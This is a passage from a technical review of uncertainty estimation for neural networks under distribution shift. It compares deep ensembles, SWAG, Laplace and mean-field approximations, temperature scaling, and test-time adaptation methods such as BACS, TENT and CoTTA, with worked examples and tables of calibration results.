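Laplace, SWAG and mean-field Gaussians each describe the region around one solution. Training from another random start usually leads to a different solution, separated from the first by a region of high loss. Averaging their predictions is useful only if those predictions differ, and distance between the weights doesn't guarantee this, since swapping two neurons along with their connections moves the weights a long way but changes no prediction. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared the networks' predictions. They found that ensembles tend to reach solutions that predict differently, while common variational methods tend to stay around one solution.

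A deep ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ times as much compute to train and run as a single network, and $M$ times as much storage. Ensembles commonly have five members, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports diminishing returns beyond that.

Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that it does. On a toy problem, the average of 50 separately trained networks came closer to the true Bayesian prediction than a variational approximation, which was overconfident between clusters of data. Others object that no formal sampling or variational argument justifies the method. Ordinary ensemble training does not ensure that solutions appear in proportion to their posterior probability. A variant called anchored ensembling does make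 the ensemble approximate the posterior, by regularising each member towards its own random draw from the prior.

MultiSWAG combines the two approaches by fitting a SWAG Gaussian around each of $K$ separate solutions. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) gives the resulting mixture as

$$q(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathcal N(\theta;\hat\theta_k,\hat\Sigma_k).$$

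Wilson and Izmailov tested MultiSWAG on blurred CIFAR-10 images. With few solutions, both MultiSWAG and MultiSWA had a lower negative log-likelihood than a plain ensemble at every level of blur. MultiSWA averages the weights around each solution into one setting, so this improvement didn't require the Gaussians that MultiSWAG fits around each solution. The Gaussians made a clear difference only under heavy blur, where MultiSWAG beat both alternatives even with many solutions.

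Daxberger and colleagues think that relying on a single solution may limit a method less than expected. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used low confidence to flag images from other datasets.

| Method | Mean confidence on unfamiliar pictures (%) | AUROC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAP estimate | 76.1 | 92.1 |
| Laplace, last layer | 69.0 | 92.2 |
| SWAG | 68.1 | 91.3 |
| Mean-field | 58.8 | 88.7 |
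| Ensemble of five | 65.4 | 94.0 |

These results favour averaging over separate solutions, as an ensemble does, because only the ensemble was clearly better than the MAP estimate at telling the pictures apart. The Laplace approximation lowered confidence by seven points but hardly changed which pictures looked suspicious. Mean-field inference lowered confidence the most and was the worst at telling the pictures apart.

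Zhou and Levine use both kinds of approximation for different purposes. Each member of their ensemble has its own distribution, which can be as simple as a diagonal Gaussian. They use this distribution only to restrain that member's adaptation and never average over draws from it.

### A distribution over only some of the weights

One can also put a distribution over only the last layer's weights and keep the rest of the network fixed. An image then goes through the earlier layers once, and a small calculation at the end gives the uncertainty. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has about two million weights, for which the KFAC matrices need roughly five million numbers. Daxberger and colleagues found that, for networks that are already trained, covering only the last layer usually works better than covering every weight and takes much less computation. Other methods add noise of a chosen size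 to the last layer without fitting a posterior.

A last-layer distribution has the drawback that it can't represent uncertainty about the features the layer receives. If fog gives a truck the same features as the cars in the training set, the distribution will be narrow because the training data included many examples with those features.

For large language models, the usual small part is a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ stays fixed, and fine-tuning learns a correction,

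$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r=8$, the correction has about 66,000 parameters in place of 16.8 million. If the adapters first appear when the model is in use, the training set provides no posterior for them. Corrales and Ríos Insua suggest starting from a single value, such as zero, or from a broad Gaussian.

The table summarises the costs for a network with $P$ weights, an average over $S$ draws and an ensemble of $M$ members.

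| Method | Extra training | Numbers stored | Network runs per prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace, last layer | One pass over the training set | $P$ plus last-layer curvature | 1 |
| SWAG-Diagonal | More epochs at a constant step size | $2P$ | $S$ |
| Mean-field | A new run with noisy weights | $2P$ | $S$ |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if training used dropout | $P$ | $S$ |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ runs in total | $MP$ | $M$ |
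| Mean-field over adapters | Fine-tuning with noisy adapters | $P$ plus adapter means and variances | $S$ |

In timings by Daxberger and colleagues, a five-network ensemble and mean-field inference each took two to five times as long as the MAP network. SWAG took almost twice as long to train and, with 30 draws, more than ten times as long to predict. Last-layer Laplace added almost no time. Maddox and colleagues call SWAG's training overhead negligible, counting only the running averages and not the time needed to refresh the normalisation statistics for each draw.

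### From a distribution to a probability

The prediction that takes the least compute uses only the mean of $q$. For a Laplace approximation, this is exactly the MAP prediction, so fitting the Gaussian does not change the confidence.

Averaging draws is the most general method, but it is noisy. Suppose the logit for "truck" over "car" is Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 4. Numerical integration gives an average probability of 0.870 for "truck". The probabilities from individual draws have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so an average of ten has a standard error of 0.06 and could easily be 0.81 or 0.93. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt S$, where $S$ is the number of draws, so reducing it to 0.02 takes nearly a hundred. Daxberger and colleagues describe 10 or 20 draws as standard.

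The third method avoids drawing networks by treating the logit as linear in the parameters near the solution:

$$\eta_\theta(x)\approx\eta_{\theta^*}(x)+J(x)^\top(\theta-\theta^*),\qquad s^2=J(x)^\top\Sigma\,J(x).$$

Here $J$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the parameters, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $q$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the logit. A Gaussian over the parameters then gives a Gaussian over the logit, with mean $\mu=\eta_{\theta^*}(x)$. Computing $J$ for every picture takes a lot of computation if $q$ covers the whole network. For the last layer, $J$ is the features the network has already computed, and the linear formula is exact.

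What remains is to average the logistic function over a Gaussian, which takes two steps:

1. Replace $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ with $\Phi(\eta\sqrt{\pi/8})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The factor makes the two curves equally steep at zero.
2. Average $\Phi$ exactly, which again gives $\Phi$ but with a smaller argument, and convert back to the logistic function.

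The result is

$$p(\text{truck}\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa\mu}},\qquad \kappa=\Bigl(1+\frac{\pi s^2}{8}\Bigr)^{-1/2}.$$

In the example, $\kappa=(1+\pi/2)^{-1/2}=0.624$, so the logit shrinks from 3 to 1.87 and the probability falls from 0.953 to 0.867. This approximation is within 0.004 of the exact average and requires one run through the network.

Since $\kappa$ is always positive, the formula changes only the confidence of a two-class prediction, not the predicted class. An ensemble can change the class too, because its combined prediction can be right even when one member is wrong.

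The formula may help against entropy minimisation in particular. Suppose TENT changes the earlier layers so that the features a truck produces double, while the last layer and its covariance stay the same. With no bias term, the mean logit rises to 6 and the variance to 16. The plug-in probability is then 0.998, but the shrunken probability is 0.902. The shrunken probability can't pass 0.916 however far the features grow in that direction, because the standard deviation grows as fast as the mean. This protection depends on the features growing in a direction that already had some variance, so the model can still make a confident mistake if they turn towards a direction with little variance.

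The prediction rule and the choice of $q$ interact in one case. Laplace methods usually drop the part of the curvature that could be negative, and the resulting matrix matches the linearised network better than the original network. Full networks drawn from a Gaussian built with that matrix can predict badly, and Daxberger and colleagues recommend linearising instead. With a Gaussian over the logits, one can still draw logits rather than networks, which took only about 20% longer than using $\kappa$ in their timings.

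### More than two classes

With several classes, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the average again has no closed form. A common extension gives each class $c$ its own factor $\kappa_c$, based on the variance of that class's logit, and applies softmax to the values $\kappa_c\mu_c$. Daxberger and colleagues use this as their default and report good results. But with separate factors, adding the same constant to every logit changes the probabilities, which it shouldn't, because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

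If the logits are 3 for "truck" and 0 for "car", with variances 4 and 0, the factors are 0.624 and 1, and "truck" gets a probability of 0.867, as before. Adding 10 to both logits doesn't change the original network's prediction, but the shrunken logits become 8.11 and 10, so the probability of "truck" drops to 0.131 and the predicted class changes to "car". The problem disappears if all the variances are equal.

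Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, derive formulas that use only differences. The most complete gives class $k$ the value

$$\Biggl[1+\sum_{i\neq k}\exp\Biggl(-\frac{\mu_k-\mu_i}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\bigl(s_k^2+s_i^2-2s_{ik}\bigr)}}\Biggr)\Biggr]^{-1},$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the covariance of the two logits, and then rescales the values to sum to one. In the example, this gives 0.867 with or without the added constant. It also ignores noise that moves all the logits together, as it should. A full set of covariances is expensive for a thousand classes, so Lu and colleagues also offer simpler versions that use only the variances.

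Another solution is to change the output function. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, replace softmax with a separate logistic function or $\Phi$ for each class. The average can then be computed accurately without sampling. Unlike with softmax, adding the same constant to every logit changes the output, so per-class shrinkage makes sense. They report better uncertainty estimates than sampling with softmax gives, on datasets up to the size of ImageNet.

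### Temperature scaling

Lu and colleagues point out that shrinking the logits by $\kappa$ is the same as dividing them by a temperature that depends on the image. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for calibrating networks, instead divides every logit by the same number $T$, fitted on held-out labels.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of whether a posterior improves on this simpler correction. It fine-tuned Qwen3 language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and versions that also accept images, on questions with a fixed set of answers. Because the fine-tuning used labels, the study tests the approximations but not adaptation to an unlabelled stream. Every method used adapters with $r=8$, sampling methods averaged ten predictions, and results are means over four random seeds.

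The comparison includes three recent methods besides the standard ones. BLoB learns a mean-field Gaussian over the matrix $A$. ScalaBL learns one over only $r$ numbers per adapter. TFB takes a trained adapter and searches for the most noise it can add while only slightly worsening the adapter's NLL on the training set. The table shows results for the eight-billion-parameter model on Winogrande, a set of two-option fill-in-the-blank questions, after training on 640 or 10,234 questions.

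| Method | ECE, 640 (%) | NLL, 640 | ECE, 10,234 (%) | NLL, 10,234 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single adapter | 22.7 | 2.61 | 5.3 | 0.362 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.6 | 0.58 | 5.8 | 0.369 |
| Dropout | 22.5 | 2.37 | 5.3 | 0.359 |
| Ensemble of ten | 19.8 | 1.80 | 5.2 | 0.358 |
| Laplace | 18.9 | 0.61 | 2.3 | 0.338 |
| TFB | 19.9 | 1.87 | 4.1 | 0.361 |
| BLoB | 10.8 | 0.61 | 3.5 | 0.356 |
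| ScalaBL | 12.5 | 0.65 | 2.3 | 0.390 |

With 640 questions, every method's accuracy was between 76% and 77%, so the methods differed almost entirely in their confidence. The single adapter was severely overconfident. Temperature scaling, which fits one number, corrected most of this and had the best NLL, although BLoB had a better Brier score (0.341 against 0.366). With 10,234 questions most of the gaps closed, as expected, since more labels leave less uncertainty about the parameters.

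Training time may exaggerate the trend. Samplawski and colleagues trained every run for 5,000 steps of four questions each by default, which is about 31 passes over the small set but only two over the large one. Some of the single adapter's overconfidence on the small set therefore probably comes from overfitting, and stopping earlier might have reduced it.

Temperature scaling also had the advantage of a validation set with 30,164 labelled Winogrande questions, which a user with 640 labels wouldn't have. Fitting a single number takes far fewer labels, so the result would probably hold with a smaller set, but the method does need labels that the adapter hasn't trained on. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier will likely find it simpler to collect a validation set and fit a temperature than to use Bayesian adaptation. They see more promise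 in Bayesian methods when the model knows little about the subject and labels are scarce, for example when using uncertainty to choose which questions to label next.

The ensemble performed weakly, which differs from the results on images. One likely reason is that all ten members share pretrained weights and differ only in their adapters, so they may be much more alike than networks trained separately from random initializations.

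The Laplace approximation looks much less attractive here than it did to Daxberger and colleagues. It needed far more memory than the other methods on large models and ran more slowly than a single adapter. This version covers adapters throughout the network, so it can't use the last-layer shortcut. It could also lower confidence far too much. On a set of easy science questions, the eight-billion-parameter model was right 96.3% of the time but had an expected calibration error of 35.1%. Overconfidence can account for at most 3.7 points of that error, so nearly all of it came from underconfidence.

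In an experiment closer to the roadside camera example, Samplawski and colleagues added noise to radiology images without adapting the model to the noisy images. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, the single adapter still had low entropy on the questions it got wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace became much more uncertain. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

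Evidence on temperature scaling under other shifts is mixed. Daxberger and colleagues tested last-layer Laplace on real changes of setting, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from later years. It was much better calibrated than the MAP estimate, but only about as good as temperature scaling and ensembles. Zhou and Levine cite Ovadia and colleagues' finding that ensembles do well on shifted data compared with recalibration on source data alone. None of these networks changed after deployment. As TENT adapts a network, the logits keep growing, so a temperature fitted beforehand becomes outdated. This may partly explain why a temperature fitted on clean images worked poorly for TENT in tests by Nam and colleagues.

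## Controlled comparisons of ensembles with single adapted models

Testing whether averaging helps a classifier that is still learning requires adapting a single network and an ensemble in the same way on the same images, then comparing their confidence. Zhou and Levine ran the most direct test of this kind, using their method Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift (BACS). Their work builds on two earlier studies of ensembles on corrupted images, one in which the networks didn't adapt and one in which only their normalisation statistics changed.

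### Ensembles before entropy minimisation

Ovadia and colleagues tested networks without adaptation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 kinds of corruption at five severities, giving 80 test sets for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the median ECE over these sets was 12.7% for a single network, 4.9% for a single network with a temperature fitted on clean images, and 3.7% for an ensemble of ten. At the upper quartile, the figures were 28.8%, 18.0% and 11.0%. The temperature did almost as well as the ensemble on the typical test set but fell behind on the harder ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly reports that, for classifiers of geospatial images under cloud, a temperature fitted on clean images left the ECE essentially unchanged, and ensembles helped only partly.

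An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many parameters as one member, which might explain its advantage. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, which roughly quadruples the computation in most layers. The wider network was no more accurate or better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. However, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a larger single network can match an ensemble's robustness and uncertainty estimates on shifted data. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Abe and colleagues studied single networks about as accurate as the ensemble, while Ovadia and colleagues' wider network did not match the ensemble's accuracy.

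In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) tested ensembles of ten models that recomputed their normalisation statistics on each test batch. On CIFAR-10-C, the Brier score of these ensembles hardly changed as the corruption grew stronger. On ImageNet-C, they had the best accuracy and Brier score in the comparison, but recomputing the statistics made their ECE worse. Nado and colleagues suspected that this was due to the number of bins used to compute ECE, but Zhou and Levine's results, below, point to another cause.

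On ImageNet-v2, a newly collected test set without artificial corruption, recomputing the statistics lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 65.5% to 62.1% and raised its ECE from 2.0% to 2.6%. For a single network, accuracy fell by a similar amount but ECE improved from 8.5% to 6.5%.

### The BACS algorithm

BACS adds entropy minimisation to such an ensemble. It has three steps:

1. Train ten networks from different random starts on the labelled pictures. Around each network $i$, fit a diagonal Gaussian $q_i$ with SWAG-Diagonal.
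2. When the new pictures $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_m$ arrive, start each network at the mean of its Gaussian and adapt all of its weights separately from the other networks:

$$\hat\theta_i=\arg\max_\theta\Bigl\{\log q_i(\theta)-\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m H(Y\mid\tilde x_j,\theta)\Bigr\}.$$

3. Average the ten predictions with equal weights:

$$p(y\mid\tilde x)=\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}p(y\mid\tilde x,\hat\theta_i).$$

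(The appendix to the paper prints the objective with the sign of the entropy reversed, which would make the networks less confident. The formula above follows the main text and the algorithm.)

Since $q_i$ is a diagonal Gaussian with means $\mu_{ij}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{ij}$, its logarithm is a weighted squared distance:

$$\log q_i(\theta)=-\frac12\sum_j\frac{(\theta_j-\mu_{ij})^2}{\sigma_{ij}^2}+\text{const}.$$

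Moving a weight by 0.02 incurs a penalty of 2 if the weight's standard deviation is 0.01, but only 0.02 if the standard deviation is 0.1. So the weights that varied a lot during training can change freely, and the others much less.

BACS never draws a network from $q_i$, so it averages only over ten separate solutions. It's unclear whether drawing several networks around each solution would help. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) compared plain ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks, without adaptation. Once the ensembles were large enough, the plain ones did better on data like the training data but worse on unfamiliar data.

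The penalty and the averaging are separate, so one can remove either. Removing the averaging leaves a single network with the penalty, which is the MAP estimate in Zhou and Levine's model. For the version without the penalty, they used TENT on either one network or all ten. All versions start from the same trained networks, and the single-network scores are means over the same ten.

However, the comparison with TENT measures the combined effect of adding the penalty and adapting every weight, because BACS changes all the weights while TENT changes only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. On ImageNet the learning rates differ too, because Zhou and Levine tuned them separately on four corruptions outside the test set.

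### Averaging against the penalty

In the main experiments, each method adapted on the whole test set in one pass and made its predictions in a second. A roadside camera can't do this, so the online results in the table better match its situation. Each cell gives accuracy (%), NLL and ECE (%). The CIFAR rows use the highest severity, and the ImageNet-C rows average over all five. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

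| Pictures | TENT | Penalised single network | TENT ensemble | BACS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | 84.3 / 0.786 / 11.2 | 84.8 / 0.781 / 11.2 | 87.3 / 0.435 / 2.9 | 87.8 / 0.426 / 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 62.5 / 2.047 / 22.8 | 63.1 / 2.090 / 24.1 | 67.8 / 1.318 / 5.9 | 68.3 / 1.324 / 6.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 57.1 / 2.035 / 3.4 | 58.1 / 2.036 / 4.3 | 62.4 / 1.788 / 10.1 | 63.0 / 1.726 / 8.3 |
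| ImageNet-C, online | 54.1 / 2.330 / 9.5 | 56.1 / 2.171 / 7.1 | 60.2 / 2.093 / 18.3 | 61.8 / 1.911 / 15.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 41.1 / 2.967 / 2.7 | 43.6 / 2.909 / 10.7 | 45.8 / 2.726 / 10.3 | 47.3 / 2.565 / 4.3 |

On CIFAR-10-C, nearly all of the improvement comes from averaging, which lowers NLL by 0.35 with or without the penalty. The penalty lowers NLL by less than 0.01 on CIFAR-10-C and makes it slightly worse on CIFAR-100-C. The tables have no error bars, so we can't tell whether a difference as small as 2.9% versus 3.0% ECE is real.

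The penalised version matters more on ImageNet-C, especially online. There it lowers NLL by 0.16 for a single network and 0.18 for an ensemble, while averaging lowers it by 0.24 to 0.26. Averaging still accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, adding about six points compared with about two from the penalised version.

Zhou and Levine also ran TENT and BACS online on the CIFAR sets. On CIFAR-10-C, BACS had an NLL of 0.424 and an ECE of 2.9%, while TENT had an NLL of 0.725 and an ECE of 9.9%. On CIFAR-100-C, the NLL was 1.32 for BACS and 3.27 for TENT. The size of that last gap isn't very informative, because TENT's result is strange. Its accuracy was higher than in the two-pass experiment, but its NLL was much worse.

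### Is the gain only higher accuracy?

An ensemble makes fewer mistakes than its members, and this alone improves NLL, so a better NLL does not necessarily mean better uncertainty estimates. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) raises this concern about networks that classify data arranged as graphs, where ensembles raised the likelihood of the test labels by less than 1%. Some single networks and ensembles in the CIFAR results have similar accuracy, so comparing their NLL gives a rough check.

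On CIFAR-100-C, a single network had 63.5% accuracy after five passes of TENT, and an ensemble that only recomputed its normalisation statistics had 64.2%. The single network's NLL was 2.20 and its ECE was 25.9%, compared with 1.46 and 5.2% for the ensemble. On CIFAR-10-C, their accuracies were 85.2% and 86.0%, and their NLLs were 0.85 and 0.47. A difference of less than one point in accuracy can't explain gaps this large. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since five passes of entropy minimisation also raised the single network's confidence, but single networks that only recomputed their statistics had high ECEs as well (12.0% and 23.8%).

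These last figures also bear on Zhou and Levine's reason for averaging, that entropy minimisation makes each network overconfident. On the CIFAR sets, most of the miscalibration was there before any entropy step, and one pass of TENT lowered a single network's ECE slightly, to 11.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 22.8% on CIFAR-100-C. The harm came between the first and fifth passes, when NLL rose from 0.786 to 0.848 on CIFAR-10-C and from 2.05 to 2.20 on CIFAR-100-C, even though accuracy improved by about one point on each.

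On CIFAR-10-C, averaging lowered NLL by 0.39 for networks with recomputed statistics and by 0.35 for networks adapted with TENT. If averaging mainly repaired the damage from entropy minimisation, its benefit should have been larger after TENT. It was larger when Zhou and Levine trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, another collection of photographs, using the nine classes the two share. There, TENT raised a single network's NLL from 0.793 to 0.883, but the ensemble's only from 0.530 to 0.534. So averaging can reduce the harm from entropy minimisation, but much of its benefit in these experiments is unrelated to adaptation.

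### Why ECE gets worse on ImageNet-C

On ImageNet-C, BACS improves NLL from TENT's 2.035 to 1.726, but ECE rises from 3.4% to 8.3%. In the online setting, ECE rises from 9.5% to 15.0%. Zhou and Levine note that ensembling worsens ECE. They don't say whether the ensemble is overconfident or underconfident, but one can work this out for the two-pass results.

A classifier's mean confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE. For the penalised single networks, this limit is $58.1+4.3$, or about 62.3% using unrounded figures. Averaging can't raise confidence above the members' mean, so the mean confidence of BACS is also at most 62.3%. This is below its accuracy of 63.0%, so BACS must be underconfident on average. By the same argument, the TENT ensemble is also underconfident, because its mean confidence is at most 60.5% and its accuracy is 62.4%.

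The single networks were close to calibrated, and averaging made the predictions both more accurate and less confident. Wu and Gales found the same effect in ensembles of calibrated members. It also explains the poor ECE that Nado and colleagues saw on ImageNet-C better than binning does. Zhou and Levine binned differently, into 20 groups of equal size, and their ensemble's ECE still rose from 7.3% to 25.9% when it recomputed its statistics. Entropy minimisation then reduced the ECE to 10.1%. Raising confidence was the right correction in this case, whereas a long run of TENT needs its confidence lowered.

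On the same ImageNet-R images, averaging raised the ECE of TENT's networks from 2.7% to 10.3% but lowered that of the penalised networks from 10.7% to 4.3%. At least some of the penalised networks' calibration error must have been overconfidence, because averaging can only lower mean confidence and so couldn't have corrected pure underconfidence. Whether averaging improves ECE thus depends on how overconfident the members are, which nobody can measure on an unlabelled stream. Averaging improved NLL in every pair in the table, as Jensen's inequality guarantees.

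### When the penalty helps and when it hurts

Without the penalty, adapting every weight reduced accuracy to nearly zero on many ImageNet-C corruptions. TENT avoids this by changing few parameters. The penalty makes it possible to change all of them, but it doesn't always prevent this failure. BACS itself fell to nearly zero accuracy at the highest severity of the contrast corruption, and averaging ten networks can't help when all of them fail.

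The penalty can also be too strong. Zhou and Levine trained networks on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and tested them on handwritten digits (MNIST). In this experiment, they also ran BACS without its penalty while still adapting every weight, which isolates the penalty's effect.

| Method | Passes | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble, no adaptation | 0 | 79.5 | 0.737 | 3.9 |
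| TENT ensemble | 1 | 79.5 | 0.887 | 9.3 |
| TENT ensemble | 10 | 86.9 | 0.578 | 6.4 |
| BACS | 1 | 84.1 | 0.602 | 5.6 |
| BACS | 10 | 86.3 | 0.555 | 5.1 |
| BACS without penalty | 1 | 87.3 | 0.421 | 2.6 |
| BACS without penalty | 10 | 93.0 | 0.237 | 2.4 |

The penalty kept the networks too close to their starting points for such a large shift. Zhou and Levine acknowledge that a diagonal Gaussian is probably a poor estimate of the true posterior and can constrain the networks too much. Removing the penalty gives the best result on handwritten digits but a useless classifier on some ImageNet-C corruptions, and without labels it's hard to tell which to expect.

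A camera will often capture ordinary clear-weather images, which require no adaptation. On the uncorrupted CIFAR-10 test set, NLL was 0.122 for an ensemble without adaptation, 0.134 for BACS and 0.172 for a single network without adaptation. Averaging still improved NLL on this set, but adaptation made it slightly worse.

### Members that fail

Few later studies have adapted more than one network. The closest is *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (St-Aubin and Shelhamer, 2026), which pairs a large network with a small one of a different design. It adapts both with TENT, predicting each batch before learning from it. It averages logits, each divided by a fixed temperature, while BACS averages probabilities.

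Averaging logits can give a more confident prediction than any of the individual networks gives. Suppose two networks give three classes the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.01, 0.49). Averaging the probabilities gives the first class 0.50, but averaging the logits gives it 0.78.

Averaging logits also gives a confident network more influence than averaging probabilities does. Suppose one network gives "truck" a probability of 0.6, while another has collapsed and gives every picture a "truck" logit of −10, which means near-certainty that it is a car. Averaging the logits gives "car" a probability of 0.99, while averaging the probabilities gives it 0.70. If nine networks gave "truck" 0.6 and one had collapsed, averaging the probabilities would still favor "truck", with 0.54.

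St-Aubin and Shelhamer observed this kind of failure. They paired a large vision transformer with smaller networks, one of which was a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. Under TENT, the ConvNeXt's accuracy fell to between 3% and 9% on snow, frost, fog and elastic distortion. A fixed combination of the two adapted networks averaged 43.2% accuracy over all 15 corruptions, less than the 44.2% the pair reached when only the transformer was adapted.

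Changing each network's weight in the ensemble during the stream fixed part of this. For every 256 images, the method scores each network by how confident its predictions are and how widely they spread over the classes, then gives more weight to the network with the higher score. This raised average accuracy to 45.8% and accuracy on frost from 42.0% to 53.5%. Reweighting barely helped when both networks had collapsed, as on fog.

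Confidence alone would have been a bad guide to which network was more accurate. In runs where both networks collapsed, the difference in their negative entropies had a correlation of −0.72 with the difference in their accuracies for one pair and −0.45 for the other. The equal weights in BACS are therefore probably safer than those of a proper posterior average, even though they seem a crude approximation to it. A proper average would give more weight to settings with a higher posterior density. Zhou and Levine's posterior density is higher when entropy is low, so proper weights would tend to favour a member that had collapsed into confident mistakes.

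### Computation

BACS needs about ten times the computation of a single adapted network, both in training and in use. Training one ResNet-50 took 20 hours on an eight-core Google AI chip, so the ensemble took 200 hours. Zhou and Levine didn't compare BACS with a single network that used a similar amount of computation. Running TENT for five passes instead of one made the single network's NLL worse, so more updates don't help it match BACS, but a larger network might.

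St-Aubin and Shelhamer measured computation in billions of arithmetic operations (GFLOPs) per image. The table covers the transformer paired with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with a reset before each corruption.

| Configuration | Accuracy (%) | GFLOPs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, no gradient steps | 40.4 | 33.7 |
| Transformer with TENT | 42.9 | 67.2 |
| ResNet-50 with TENT | 43.9 | 16.1 |
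| Pair, no gradient steps | 46.1 | 41.9 |
| Pair with TENT, changing weights | 52.5 | 83.3 |

The pair without gradient steps, whose ResNet-50 still recomputes its normalisation statistics, is more accurate than the adapted transformer and needs almost 40% less computation. When computation is limited, adding a second network can therefore be a better use of it than adapting the first. Adapting both networks takes about a quarter more computation than adapting the transformer alone and raises accuracy by nearly ten points. An ensemble of ten would need much more computation, but the study reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the pair's confidence is any better.

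Accuracy and confidence may require different training. With fixed weights, the pair reached 59.1% when both networks minimised the entropy of their combined prediction, compared with 52.2% when each minimised its own. But minimising the combined entropy also penalises the disagreement that averaging relies on. It can also lower accuracy, as it did for the pair with the ConvNeXt, which reached 38.6% with this training and 41.0% without adaptation.

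Other ways to save computation make ensemble members somewhat less diverse. BatchEnsemble trains members that share most of their weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10-C without adaptation and found that it behaves more like one network than like an ensemble, while separately trained networks had the best accuracy and calibration. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), which introduced pairing a large network with a small one, notes that networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to reach the same region of low loss and so differ too little. Zhou and Levine trained every member from scratch, which is rarely practical for today's largest models.

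Theory doesn't give a general answer about how best to use a fixed budget either. In simulations without distribution shift, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds that whether an ensemble or one wider model does better depends on the widths and ensemble sizes allowed. When ensembles were limited to 32 members, the widest single model had a lower loss at large budgets than ensembles of narrower models.

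*Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) plots the calibration of language models that classify text against the compute they use. On easy science questions, no method beat temperature scaling or a pair of models on both ECE and compute. When calibration was measured by NLL instead, this was also true of the mean-field method BLoB. These models learned from labels, so the result concerns how much compute averaging takes, not how much it helps during adaptation without labels.

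### Recalibrated comparisons

A fair test would also recalibrate both the ensemble and the single networks. The single networks would benefit from lower confidence on CIFAR-10-C, and BACS would benefit from higher confidence on ImageNet-C. Recalibration would probably shrink the ensemble's advantage in NLL on CIFAR-10-C and increase it on ImageNet-C, where the ensemble has the larger calibration error. Zhou and Levine could have used the labelled images from their four tuning corruptions for this, but they report no recalibrated scores.

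*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* distinguishes fitting a temperature for each ensemble member, fitting one shared temperature before averaging the members' predictions, and fitting one after averaging. Only the last is certain to leave the ensemble's predicted classes unchanged, so it is the cleanest way to separate confidence from accuracy.

St-Aubin and Shelhamer's results suggest that labels from other corruptions are useful but imperfect for fitting temperatures, which in their method also set each network's weight. With temperatures fitted on clean pictures, the unadapted transformer and ConvNeXt together reached 38.1%, less than the transformer alone, because the ConvNeXt is better only on clean pictures. Fitting the temperatures on four other corruptions raised this to 41.0%, and fitting them with labels from each test corruption raised it to 42.2%.

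A temperature fitted before adaptation becomes outdated for an ensemble, as it does for a single network. On ImageNet-C, an ensemble with no entropy-minimization steps had an ECE of 25.9%, while BACS had 15.0% online and 8.3% after a full pass.

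## Experiments that use a posterior but predict with one model

Most of the ensemble experiments reset the networks before each corruption. A classifier on a roadside camera isn't reset when conditions change from fog to dusk, so whatever it learned wrongly in the fog stays in its parameters. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran TENT through all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C in one stream. Its error rate was 37% on the first corruption and 90% on the last, where recomputing the normalisation statistics alone gave 41%.

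Two Bayesian methods, PETAL and VCoTTA, are designed to stop this build-up of errors. Both fit a posterior to the training data but use it mainly to restrain the updates. Both build on a method without a posterior, CoTTA, which Wang, Fink and colleagues proposed.

### CoTTA

CoTTA keeps two copies of the network. The student learns by gradient steps, while the teacher provides the targets for those steps (pseudo-labels) and makes the predictions. For each batch:

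1. The teacher predicts class probabilities $y'$. If the original network has low confidence in a picture, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of it.
2. The student takes a step that lowers the cross-entropy $-\sum_c y'_c\log y_c$ between the teacher's probabilities and its own.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's: $\theta'\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta'+0.001\,\theta$.
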